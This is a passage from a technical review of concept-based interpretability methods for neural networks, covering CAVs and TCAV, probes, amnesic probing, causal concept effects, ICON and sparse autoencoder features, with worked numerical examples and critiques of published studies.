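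which is about 42 degrees away from the concept's shift. Now let the logit be $0.5a_1 + a_2$, so its gradient is (0.5, 1) everywhere.

| | Along the shift, (1, 0) | Along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between pictures with and without the concept | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy in detecting the concept | 69% | 87% |
| Sensitivity of the logit | 0.5 | −0.4 |

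Adding the concept raises the logit by 0.5, so the TCAV score should be 1, but the classifier's direction gives a score of 0. Scaling that direction to length 1 changes the sensitivity to −0.30 but doesn't change its sign. More pictures would only bring the CAV closer to (1, −0.9). Testing the CAV on held-out pictures would give the analyst more confidence in it, because it detects the concept much better than the true shift does.

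The example is consistent with the linear view, because the concept shifts every picture's activations in exactly the same way. The mistake is to use a direction that is good for *detecting* the concept to predict the effect of *adding* it. This distinction may also help explain why, in Wu and colleagues' steering tests, a linear classifier detected concepts about as well as the difference between averages but was much worse at producing them.

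Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose *pattern-based* CAVs as a remedy. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activations. A pattern-based CAV comes from predicting each activation separately from the label $t$:

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

When $t$ has only two values, this vector points along the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the example, the noise averages out and the result approaches (1, 0).

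To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pictures that they could show to a network with and without a concept. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. Subtracting the network's activations for the two versions of a picture gave them the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to these true directions than CAVs from a classifier, but the classifier's CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

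The researchers also used the cartoon birds to test TCAV scores. Each class had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. In two of the three networks, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third network, every method reached the maximum distance. The researchers reported only the distance from 0.5, which is the same for scores of 0 and 1, so this result doesn't show how often a method got the sign wrong.

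The choice of method matters more in some cases than in others. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different ways of computing a CAV gave very similar vectors, possibly because classifiers are usually trained with a penalty on large weights. In the example, a penalty that works like adding $\lambda$ to each activation's variance changes the classifier's direction to $(1+\lambda, -0.9)$. With $\lambda = 9$, this direction is only about 5 degrees from the true shift, and the sensitivity is positive again.

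Pattern-based CAVs remove only noise that is unrelated to the concept. If the striped pictures contain more grass than the others, the difference between the averages includes grass, no matter how many pictures there are. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Entangled concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied correlated concepts in *Explaining Explainability*, using an artificial dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture, size and position, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The researchers could therefore choose which properties occurred together during training. They call a CAV *entangled* with a second concept if it also gives higher readings to pictures of that concept.

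They trained networks on three versions of the dataset and compared the CAVs for *red* and *triangle*.

| Shapes in the training pictures | Similarity between the two CAVs | Concepts with high TCAV scores for "striped triangles" |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of colour, shape and texture | No positive similarity | *Striped*, *triangle* |
| Only triangles can be red, but they can have other colours | Slightly positive | *Striped*, *triangle*, *red* |
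| All red shapes are triangles and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept | Not reported |

Colour isn't part of the definition of "striped triangles", so *red* shouldn't have scored highly in the second version. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red and that entanglement had produced a misleading score.

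The conclusion is plausible, but the lack of errors is weak evidence for it. In that dataset, anything both red and striped is a triangle. A network could treat red as extra evidence for a striped triangle, recognise the blue and green ones by their shape, and still make no mistakes. A red striped square would distinguish the two explanations, but the dataset excludes such squares.

The entanglement could also come from the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues took the examples of *red* from shapes that occur in the dataset, so in the second version they were all red triangles. A classifier trained on them would learn something about triangles even if the network represented colour and shape separately. Adding pictures of red squares and circles might help, though more red triangles wouldn't. If the two CAVs were still similar with those pictures, the network would be the more likely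 cause. That could well happen in the third version, where the network doesn't need to distinguish red shapes from triangles.

CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as *red* and *blue*, often had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this as the network encoding the colours in opposing directions, so that the CAV for *red* also represents "not blue" and "not green". But comparing each colour with random pictures could produce negative similarities even if the network doesn't encode the colours in opposing directions. Suppose a layer has one activation each for red, green and blue, equal to the share of shapes with that colour. Pictures of red shapes are at (1, 0, 0) and random pictures average (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the difference for *red* is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The difference for *blue* is (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔), and the cosine similarity between them is −0.5, although the network's directions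 for the colours are at right angles. With six colours, it would be −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities with six colours than with three.

### Position in the picture

A CAV for a convolutional layer has separate entries for each position, so it can represent stripes in one part of a picture. Nicolson and colleagues arranged a CAV's entries in a grid and measured its length at each position. When all the example pictures had the concept on the left, its length was close to zero on the right.

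One experiment tested whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores for *striped* and *striped on the left* were high, while those for *striped on the right* often didn't differ significantly from the scores for random CAVs. These results are correct, since the class depends on position. But an analyst whose examples happen to have stripes on the right could wrongly conclude that stripes don't matter to the class.

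Part of the dependence on position is random. With ordinary examples of *striped*, each CAV weighted some positions more than others in an irregular pattern, which changed with the random pictures. The average of 30 CAVs was nearly even across positions. Averaging doesn't remove the dependence if the concept appears more on one side of its own examples, but moving or flipping those examples can.

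### Choosing the negative examples in a melanoma test

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They tested 12 concepts that doctors use, such as *irregular streaks*, with 70 pictures for each. They also tested *ruler*, *dark corners* and *dark borders*, which come from how someone took or processed the photograph and shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

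With random pictures as the negative examples, the classifiers for the medical concepts were right only 50–65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures also had labels for whether each medical property was regular, irregular or absent. Using pictures labelled "absent" as the negative examples raised accuracy to 60–75%. Accuracy for the three photographic concepts was 80–90%.

The new negative examples changed what the CAVs represented. CAVs for opposite concepts were now often more similar to each other than to any others. The CAV for *regular vascular structures* had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for *irregular vascular structures* and zero or negative similarities with all the rest. Nicolson and colleagues suggest this happened because the two shared their negative examples. Both sets of positive examples also show blood vessels, which the negative examples lack, so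 each CAV may have represented *has visible blood vessels* more than how regular those vessels were.

The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular forms had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical CAVs gives meaningful scores, because one set is inaccurate and the other seems to represent the wrong properties. An analyst could test whether the network responds to irregular vessels in particular by using pictures of regular vessels as the negative examples, as in a relative CAV.

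The photographic concepts had better CAVs, but their scores were unclear. *Ruler* seemed to raise the melanoma logit in one layer and lower it in another, and the CAVs in those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other. The CAV for *dark borders* was concentrated at the top of the picture, which suggested that the borders in the example pictures were mostly there. Randomly flipping the examples improved the CAV's accuracy, but it remained lopsided.

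### From one layer to the next

Better examples can't settle a disagreement between layers if the layers really represent the concept differently. Nicolson and colleagues asked when a direction in one layer could be equivalent to a direction in a later one. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations $a$ into the later layer's. They call the vectors $u$ in the earlier layer and $v$ in the later one *consistent* if adding $u$ before $f$ has the same effect as adding $v$ after it, for every input:

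$$f(a+u) = f(a) + v.$$

The vector $v$ has to be the same for every $a$, so it disappears when we differentiate both sides with respect to $a$:

$$f'(a+u) = f'(a).$$

The slope of $f$ must therefore repeat every time the activations move by $u$. Integrating shows that $f$ must have the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,$$

where $g$ is a function that repeats with period $u$, $M$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. A purely linear $f$ meets the condition, with $v = Mu$. But networks have non-linear steps between their layers, and it would be a strange coincidence if one of them repeated with a CAV as its exact period.

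If a single ReLU unit is at 2, adding $u = 1$ raises its output from 2 to 3, so $v$ would have to be 1. If the unit is at −3, its output is 0 before and after, so $v$ would have to be 0. No single $v$ works for both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the sigmoid, another common non-linear step, never allows consistent vectors.

The condition is strict because it requires exact equality for every activation. If a ReLU unit were positive for all realistic inputs, it would act as a linear step on them, and $u$ and $v$ could be equivalent in practice. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured the difference between $f(a+u)$ and $f(a)+v$ in real networks, using steps of about 1% of the activations' average length. For *striped* in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the difference was smaller when $u$ and $v$ were both CAVs of the concept than when $v$ was random. But it wasn't zero,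 even when they searched for the $v$ that minimised it, so the directions in neighbouring layers are related but not equivalent.

These differences can reverse a TCAV result. In one Elements network, *cross* seemed to raise the logit for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" only in the last layer tested, while the earlier layers showed no sign of an effect. The classifiers for *striped* were more than 96% accurate in every layer.

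To find out how common such conflicts are, the researchers compared each TCAV score with the average for random CAVs in the same layer. If $q$ is the share of layers in which the concept's score is higher, the *layer consistency score* is

$$|2q - 1|.$$

The score is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split between the two directions. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that the effect has one direction in six layers and the opposite direction in the other two.

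| | Elements | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Score of 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |
| Score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If the result in each of eight layers were an independent coin toss, the average would be about 0.27, so the results agree across layers far more often than they would by chance. But someone who tests a single layer has a fair chance of picking one whose result conflicts with those of other layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

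They suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. The images they generated to match the CAVs for *car* showed box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones. This counts against the idea that a concept is one direction throughout the network, and more data wouldn't change that. It is compatible with the weaker linear view that each layer has its own direction for the concept. A contradiction between two layers may also come from something more ordinary, such as correlated noise in one of them, and the consistency score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

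### Concepts as regions

Even within one layer, a concept may not lie along a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training a network to separate classes doesn't force it to separate concepts. Suppose a layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any corner of this square, so a linear final step can recognise all four animals. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no CAV can separate them from the plain ones.

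They replace the direction with a region. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the activations for pictures with the concept and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ those for pictures without it. The *concept density* at a point $a$ is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(a, p_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(a, q_i),$$

where $k$ measures closeness, for example $k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2}$. A new picture at (0.8, 0.9) has a density of about 0.44, because it is close to the tigers, so it counts as striped. The region where the density is positive has two separate parts, one around the tigers and one around the zebras. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with a support vector machine that can bend, which takes less computation when there are many examples. They found that these regions described the arrangement of concepts in real networks substantially more accurately than CAVs did.

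The square shows that a flat boundary can fail to separate a concept, but it's less clear how often this happens. The failure depends on the four groups lying in one plane. If the tigers were moved out of that plane, a flat boundary could separate any two groups from the other two, provided that the groups were compact. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so four groups need not lie in one plane.

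The TCAV score is an attempt to measure whether the logit responds to the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead report the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region, which doesn't measure that response. In the classifier whose zebra logit was $5g$, this share could be 100% for *striped*, because zebras are striped and the network represents stripes, even though the logit depended only on grass.

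A flexible boundary also makes success easier, because with a narrow enough measure of closeness an analyst could draw a region around almost any set of example pictures, including unrelated ones. Accuracy on held-out pictures therefore matters even more than it does for a CAV. If a curved boundary does much better than a flat one on many new pictures, that is evidence against a linear representation of that concept in that layer.

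### Concepts along curves

Properties that vary continuously or in a cycle give a clearer reason to look beyond single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one such property, such as the day of the week, a year, a colour or a temperature. They looked at the main ways the activations of one layer varied. The activations lay along smooth, often curved shapes, with similar values of a property close together, and the days of the week formed a loop.

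Suppose for simplicity that the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle, about 51 degrees apart. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday both move one day ahead, but they point in almost opposite directions, 154 degrees apart, so no single vector can represent "one day later". More data would trace the circle more precisely and make this clearer.

A single direction can still detect each day fairly well. If Monday is at (1, 0), the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The direction is less useful for changing one day into another. Adding 0.38 times the direction to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), raises the dot product to 1, but the resulting point, (1, 0.78), is outside the circle and doesn't correspond to any day. So *Monday* can be detected with one direction, even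 though representing *day of the week* takes a plane and a position on a curve within it.

Bhalla and colleagues also changed the model's activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for another, such as Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence that the arrangement affects the output, but it is weaker evidence for the curve itself, because on a circle of seven days, a straight line between neighbours stays within about 10% of the curve. Mathematicians use the term "manifold" for smooth curved spaces. The researchers call their own use of it partly convention and "partly hope", and say that whether real representations meet the strict definition is still an open problem.

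Curves would also explain some puzzling results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Ideally, the same few SAE directions would span the plane containing a curve and be active everywhere along it. An SAE can also divide the curve into stretches, each with its own direction. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of these arrangements, with many partly redundant directions for each curve. On the curve for years, some features responded to years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

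A curve can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, so two SAEs trained from different starting points could represent the same curve with different features. In that case, differences between SAEs wouldn't mean that the network's representation was unstable. Changing one feature at a time would also tend to push the activations off the curve, which may be why steering with single features is often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features instead. They grouped features that were active together, or that excluded each other, more than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered the curves for temperature and colour and revealed a curve they hadn't looked for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

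### The same noun in different phrases

If concepts were fixed directions that add up, the phrase "yellow shovel" should activate everything that "shovel" activates, plus something for yellow. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by adding as many as five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns or noun phrases and comparing the SAE features active on the noun itself before and after each addition.

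Between 20% and 60% of the noun's active features typically switched off. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and in several types of SAE.

This result counts against the idea that *shovel* contributes the same set of directions wherever it appears. It doesn't show that the directions themselves change, because an SAE's directions are the same for every phrase. The result could come from the SAE rather than the network, but in artificial data made of sums of fixed directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected features. Bolik and colleagues also considered whether overlapping directions interfere with one another, or whether a specific feature replaces a general one when the phrase becomes more specific, but judged neither explanation sufficient. SAEs designed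 to reduce such replacement showed the same broad trends.

Much of the lost information may still be in the network. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, mostly on the noun. At the point where these features disappeared, about 80% had values close to zero before the SAE applied its cut-off, and few were strongly negative. Counting a feature as either on or off can therefore exaggerate a gradual change, much as counting signs does in a TCAV score. Comparing the features' strengths before and after adding the adjective would show how much of the 20–60% reflects a real change in how the model represents a shovel.

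## Whether finding a concept shows that the network uses it

A direction can be stable and accurately named even if the network doesn't use it, like the stripes direction in the classifier whose zebra logit depended only on grass.

Freiesleben's definition of representation rules out such cases by requiring part of a model to meet two conditions before it represents a concept. *Coactivation* requires the part to be active when the input contains an instance of the concept. *Functional role* requires that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a network represents addition in some part if that part is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary addition problems that it could solve before.

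Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts. One reason is that engineers can reuse most of a trained network for a new task with little new data, which wouldn't work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. TCAV results also support this view, although a CAV for *basketball* may instead represent *orange* if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples.

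The evidence that single units store these concepts is much weaker. In the original NetDissect study, the best example units overlapped with their concepts by at most 30%, and one network had 37 units linked to *airplane*. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

Freiesleben infers from this that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That doesn't follow, because removing one of 37 interchangeable units leaves 36 that perform the same function. The conclusion about single units also doesn't extend to directions. In the four-pixel example, one unit responded to stripes and the other to the same stripes shifted sideways. Neither unit is active for all striped pictures, so neither represents *striped* by Freiesleben's definition. But the direction (1, 1) does represent *striped*,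 provided the logit depends on that direction.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe tests only coactivation, and even that result can be misleading because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this learning could contribute to a probe's success. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

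| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate when the labels are meaningless, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only reflect that individual words are easier to identify there.

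Researchers still rely on such controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the standard check that a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels between sequences and retrained its probes. On a parity task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. The real probes clearly found something in the activations, but a probe for stripes in the grass classifier could pass the same check.

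### Removing a concept from the activations

The obvious test of functional role is to remove the concept and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the last layer, then deleted the directions it used. If $w$ is such a direction, with length 1, deleting it turns the activations $a$ into

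$$a - (w\cdot a)\,w,$$

so removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). They then trained another classifier on what remained, deleted its directions as well, and continued until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting hundreds of directions could harm a model's performance no matter what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

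| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removing the property | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
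| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results in the last two rows became a standard warning about probes. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing the information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model had already used it in earlier layers. But when BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it did in training, its accuracy did fall, from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends. These drops were slightly larger than those from random deletions, which suggests that BERT still uses the information a little at this layer.

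The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. This version of BERT has only 768 dimensions per layer, so removing grammatical relations meant deleting almost all of them, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the true values of the deleted property and retrained its output step. This brought accuracy to 97.3% for broad parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the overall pattern and proposed two removal methods that should delete less unrelated information.

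Removal can also miss a concept that the network uses. Suppose two activations both equal 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and the logit is whichever of them is larger. Deleting the first doesn't change the logit, because the second has the same value. *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* recommends training a new probe after the deletion to check whether the concept is still there. Elazar and colleagues do this with linear classifiers, training a new one after each deletion. However, later layers aren't linear, so they may still recover information that no linear classifier can find.

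### Changing the activations or changing the picture

TCAV's conceptual sensitivity goes further than a probe because it measures how the output responds to a small step along a CAV, but that step may lead to activations that no photograph produces. If two activations rise and fall together in every real picture, a step that raises only one of them produces a combination that never occurred in training. The network's response to that combination may be weak evidence of how it handles stripes in real pictures.

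A CAV can also score highly because the network uses a correlated concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Repainting a bar didn't change the network's answer, so the network had learned to ignore colour, but TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0.

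This can happen even in a simple example. Let $a_1$ be 1 for vertical and −1 for horizontal, let $a_2$ be 1 for green and −1 for red, and let the logit for "vertical" be $a_1$. If 90% of green bars are vertical and 90% of red bars are horizontal, the green pictures average (0.8, 1) and the red ones (−0.8, −1). The difference between these averages is (1.6, 2). A step in this direction raises $a_1$, so every sensitivity is positive and the TCAV score is 1, even though repainting a bar changes only $a_2$ and doesn't affect the logit. With equal numbers of vertical and horizontal examples in each colour, the direction would be (0, 2) and every sensitivity would be 0.

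Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the effect of changing the concept in the input itself. For a concept $C$ and a network $f$, their *causal concept effect* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big],$$

where $I$ is the picture and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept while leaving everything else the same. Simply comparing pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't would bring the correlations back in. With computer-generated bars, the researchers could repaint each one and calculate the effect exactly. For cases where nobody can do this, they trained an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept.

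| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Estimate from generated pairs | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The first row counts against TCAV because colour had no effect there, but the last three rows don't, because TCAV's score ignores the size of an effect.

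Changing the input has its own difficulties. The generator learns from the same biased pictures, so it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. When it was used to alter existing pictures instead of generating both members of a pair, the estimated effects in the second and fourth rows were 0.04 and 0.30. Some concepts exclude each other, so they can't be changed independently. The method also treats the network as a black box. Like Kim and colleagues' test on pictures without captions, it can show that the output depends on a property but not which direction inside the network is responsible.

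### Separating correlated concepts without editing pictures

Nobody can easily edit a brain scan so that it shows the same brain with a different income. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, instead divide the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts at once. The list includes the outcome that the network predicts, such as a diagnosis. The shares satisfy

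$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1,$$

where $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share credited to concept $c_k$ and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of the listed variables explains.

ICON first looks for the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, then removes that pattern and repeats the search on what remains. Within each pattern, it ranks the concepts by weight and attributes to each one only the variation that higher-ranked concepts haven't already explained. Suppose a layer's only activation tracks a person's sex exactly, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. On its own, income would seem to explain 36% of the variation. ICON ranks sex first and attributes 100% of the variation to it, which leaves none for income.

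This rule reduces false alarms but has drawbacks. If a network uses both sex and income, the stronger concept gets all the credit for what they share. If the network uses something that isn't on the list, a correlated concept on the list may get the credit.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated brain images with 100 labelled concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the network's representations. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the known answer) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in two internal layers, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.52 and 0.39. At the logit, an ordinary regression method did about as well as ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

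They then added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs and trained a skin-cancer classifier on each version of the dataset. Among the listed concepts and diagnoses, the lens's share of the importance at the logit rose from about zero to 43%. In the most useful test, they took the network trained without any lenses and examined it with sets of pictures in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON always assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a probe assigned it up to 12%. Both kinds of CAV in the comparison also overstated the lens's importance, including one computed from covariances, like the pattern-based CAVs of Pahde and colleagues.

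The probe went wrong because early layers in that network also responded to the mere presence of the lens in the picture. Later layers filtered it out, but in a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures, it remained detectable all the way to the logit.

Nobody knows for certain which concepts a network trained on real brain scans uses, so Rane and colleagues looked for independent support for ICON's results. One network recognised binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. After retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the data contained little besides sex for a network to learn from, but it is indirect evidence about the first network, because the retrained one is a different network.

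A second network estimated people's ages. A probe ranked employment status and sex as the most important concepts after age itself, but ICON gave both almost no importance. The researchers tested whether each of eight candidate concepts was still linked to the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other candidates. Only three were, and these were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age, which did not include employment status or sex.

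Although refined, ICON still measures correlation. It assumes that concepts are linear, and much of the variation in an internal layer may not affect the output. Rane and colleagues therefore treat its results as candidates for further testing.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers name SAE features after what activates them, so the names are based on coactivation. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) applied both of Freiesleben's conditions to features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They checked which words activated a feature, then amplified or suppressed it and read what the model wrote.

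| Label | What activated it | What happened when they changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee (layer 18) | Coffee words in English, German and Japanese | Amplified: a favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" | Suppressed: "coffin" gave way to words like "casket" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences (layer 18) | "Exposure" in any sense, including photography | Suppressed: the word disappeared from a text about camera settings |

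All three features meet both conditions, but the last two meet them for a different property from the one in the label. The feature in layer 29 is active for "coff", and suppressing it makes the model avoid "coff". The network does seem to use what this feature represents, but it is wrong to label it a feature for coffee.

Other failures were harder to fix by relabelling the feature. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. For each, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label better than the other four labels. After putting the features on a common scale, they found that the intended feature responded most strongly to its own set in only two of the five cases. A feature labelled as concerning drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison".

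Steering could also produce the wrong word. The model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature produced soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because Ronge and colleagues looked at one continuation for each setting. The weaker setting could have made tennis much more likely without making it the output. They also picked their examples by hand, so the study shows that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

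Success in tests like these means more if a meaningless feature would fail them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

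On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions that had random parts. One version kept every direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It scored almost as well as a fully trained SAE on how well descriptions predicted the features' activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features detected concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

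It also matched trained SAEs on a causal test (0.73 against 0.72). In this test, researchers transfer feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the transfer works well, the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken there. Even a causal test can therefore fail to show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

"Close to random" is a misleading description of this version, though, because training can still change the directions substantially. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction chosen by training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like this layer's, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Training the directions evidently matters, since the causal score of one common type of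 SAE fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 when the researchers fixed them completely.

The fixed version still shows how much chance can contribute to the score on a causal test. The test trains a selector to choose which of the dictionary's 73,728 directions to transfer, and with that many available, even random ones can be combined into a fairly useful edit. A score of 0.73 therefore cannot be interpreted without a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict against SAEs.

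### Whether the listed concepts account for the whole output

A network may use every concept on a list and also rely on something that isn't there. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure how much the list leaves out. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $C(x)$ the values of the listed concepts for input $x$. The *model completeness error* is

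$$\inf_{\eta}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\eta(C(x))\|^2},$$

the smallest typical error that any function $\eta$ could achieve in predicting the output from the concepts alone.

Suppose the zebra logit is $3s + 5g$, where $s$ is 1 if the picture contains stripes and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the same for grass. Half of the pictures contain stripes and half contain grass, independently. If the list of concepts contains only stripes, the best prediction of the logit is $3s + 2.5$. This is always wrong by 2.5, so the list is incomplete.

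If striped animals always stand on grass and the others never do, the logit is $8s$. The list then has a completeness error of zero, even though it omits the more important cause. The error would also be zero if the logit were $5g$ and the network didn't use stripes at all. Completeness therefore depends on the pictures, and a complete list can consist of concepts that the network ignores.

Many methods, including SAEs, also rebuild the activations from the concepts. Kůr and colleagues prove that in this case

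$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

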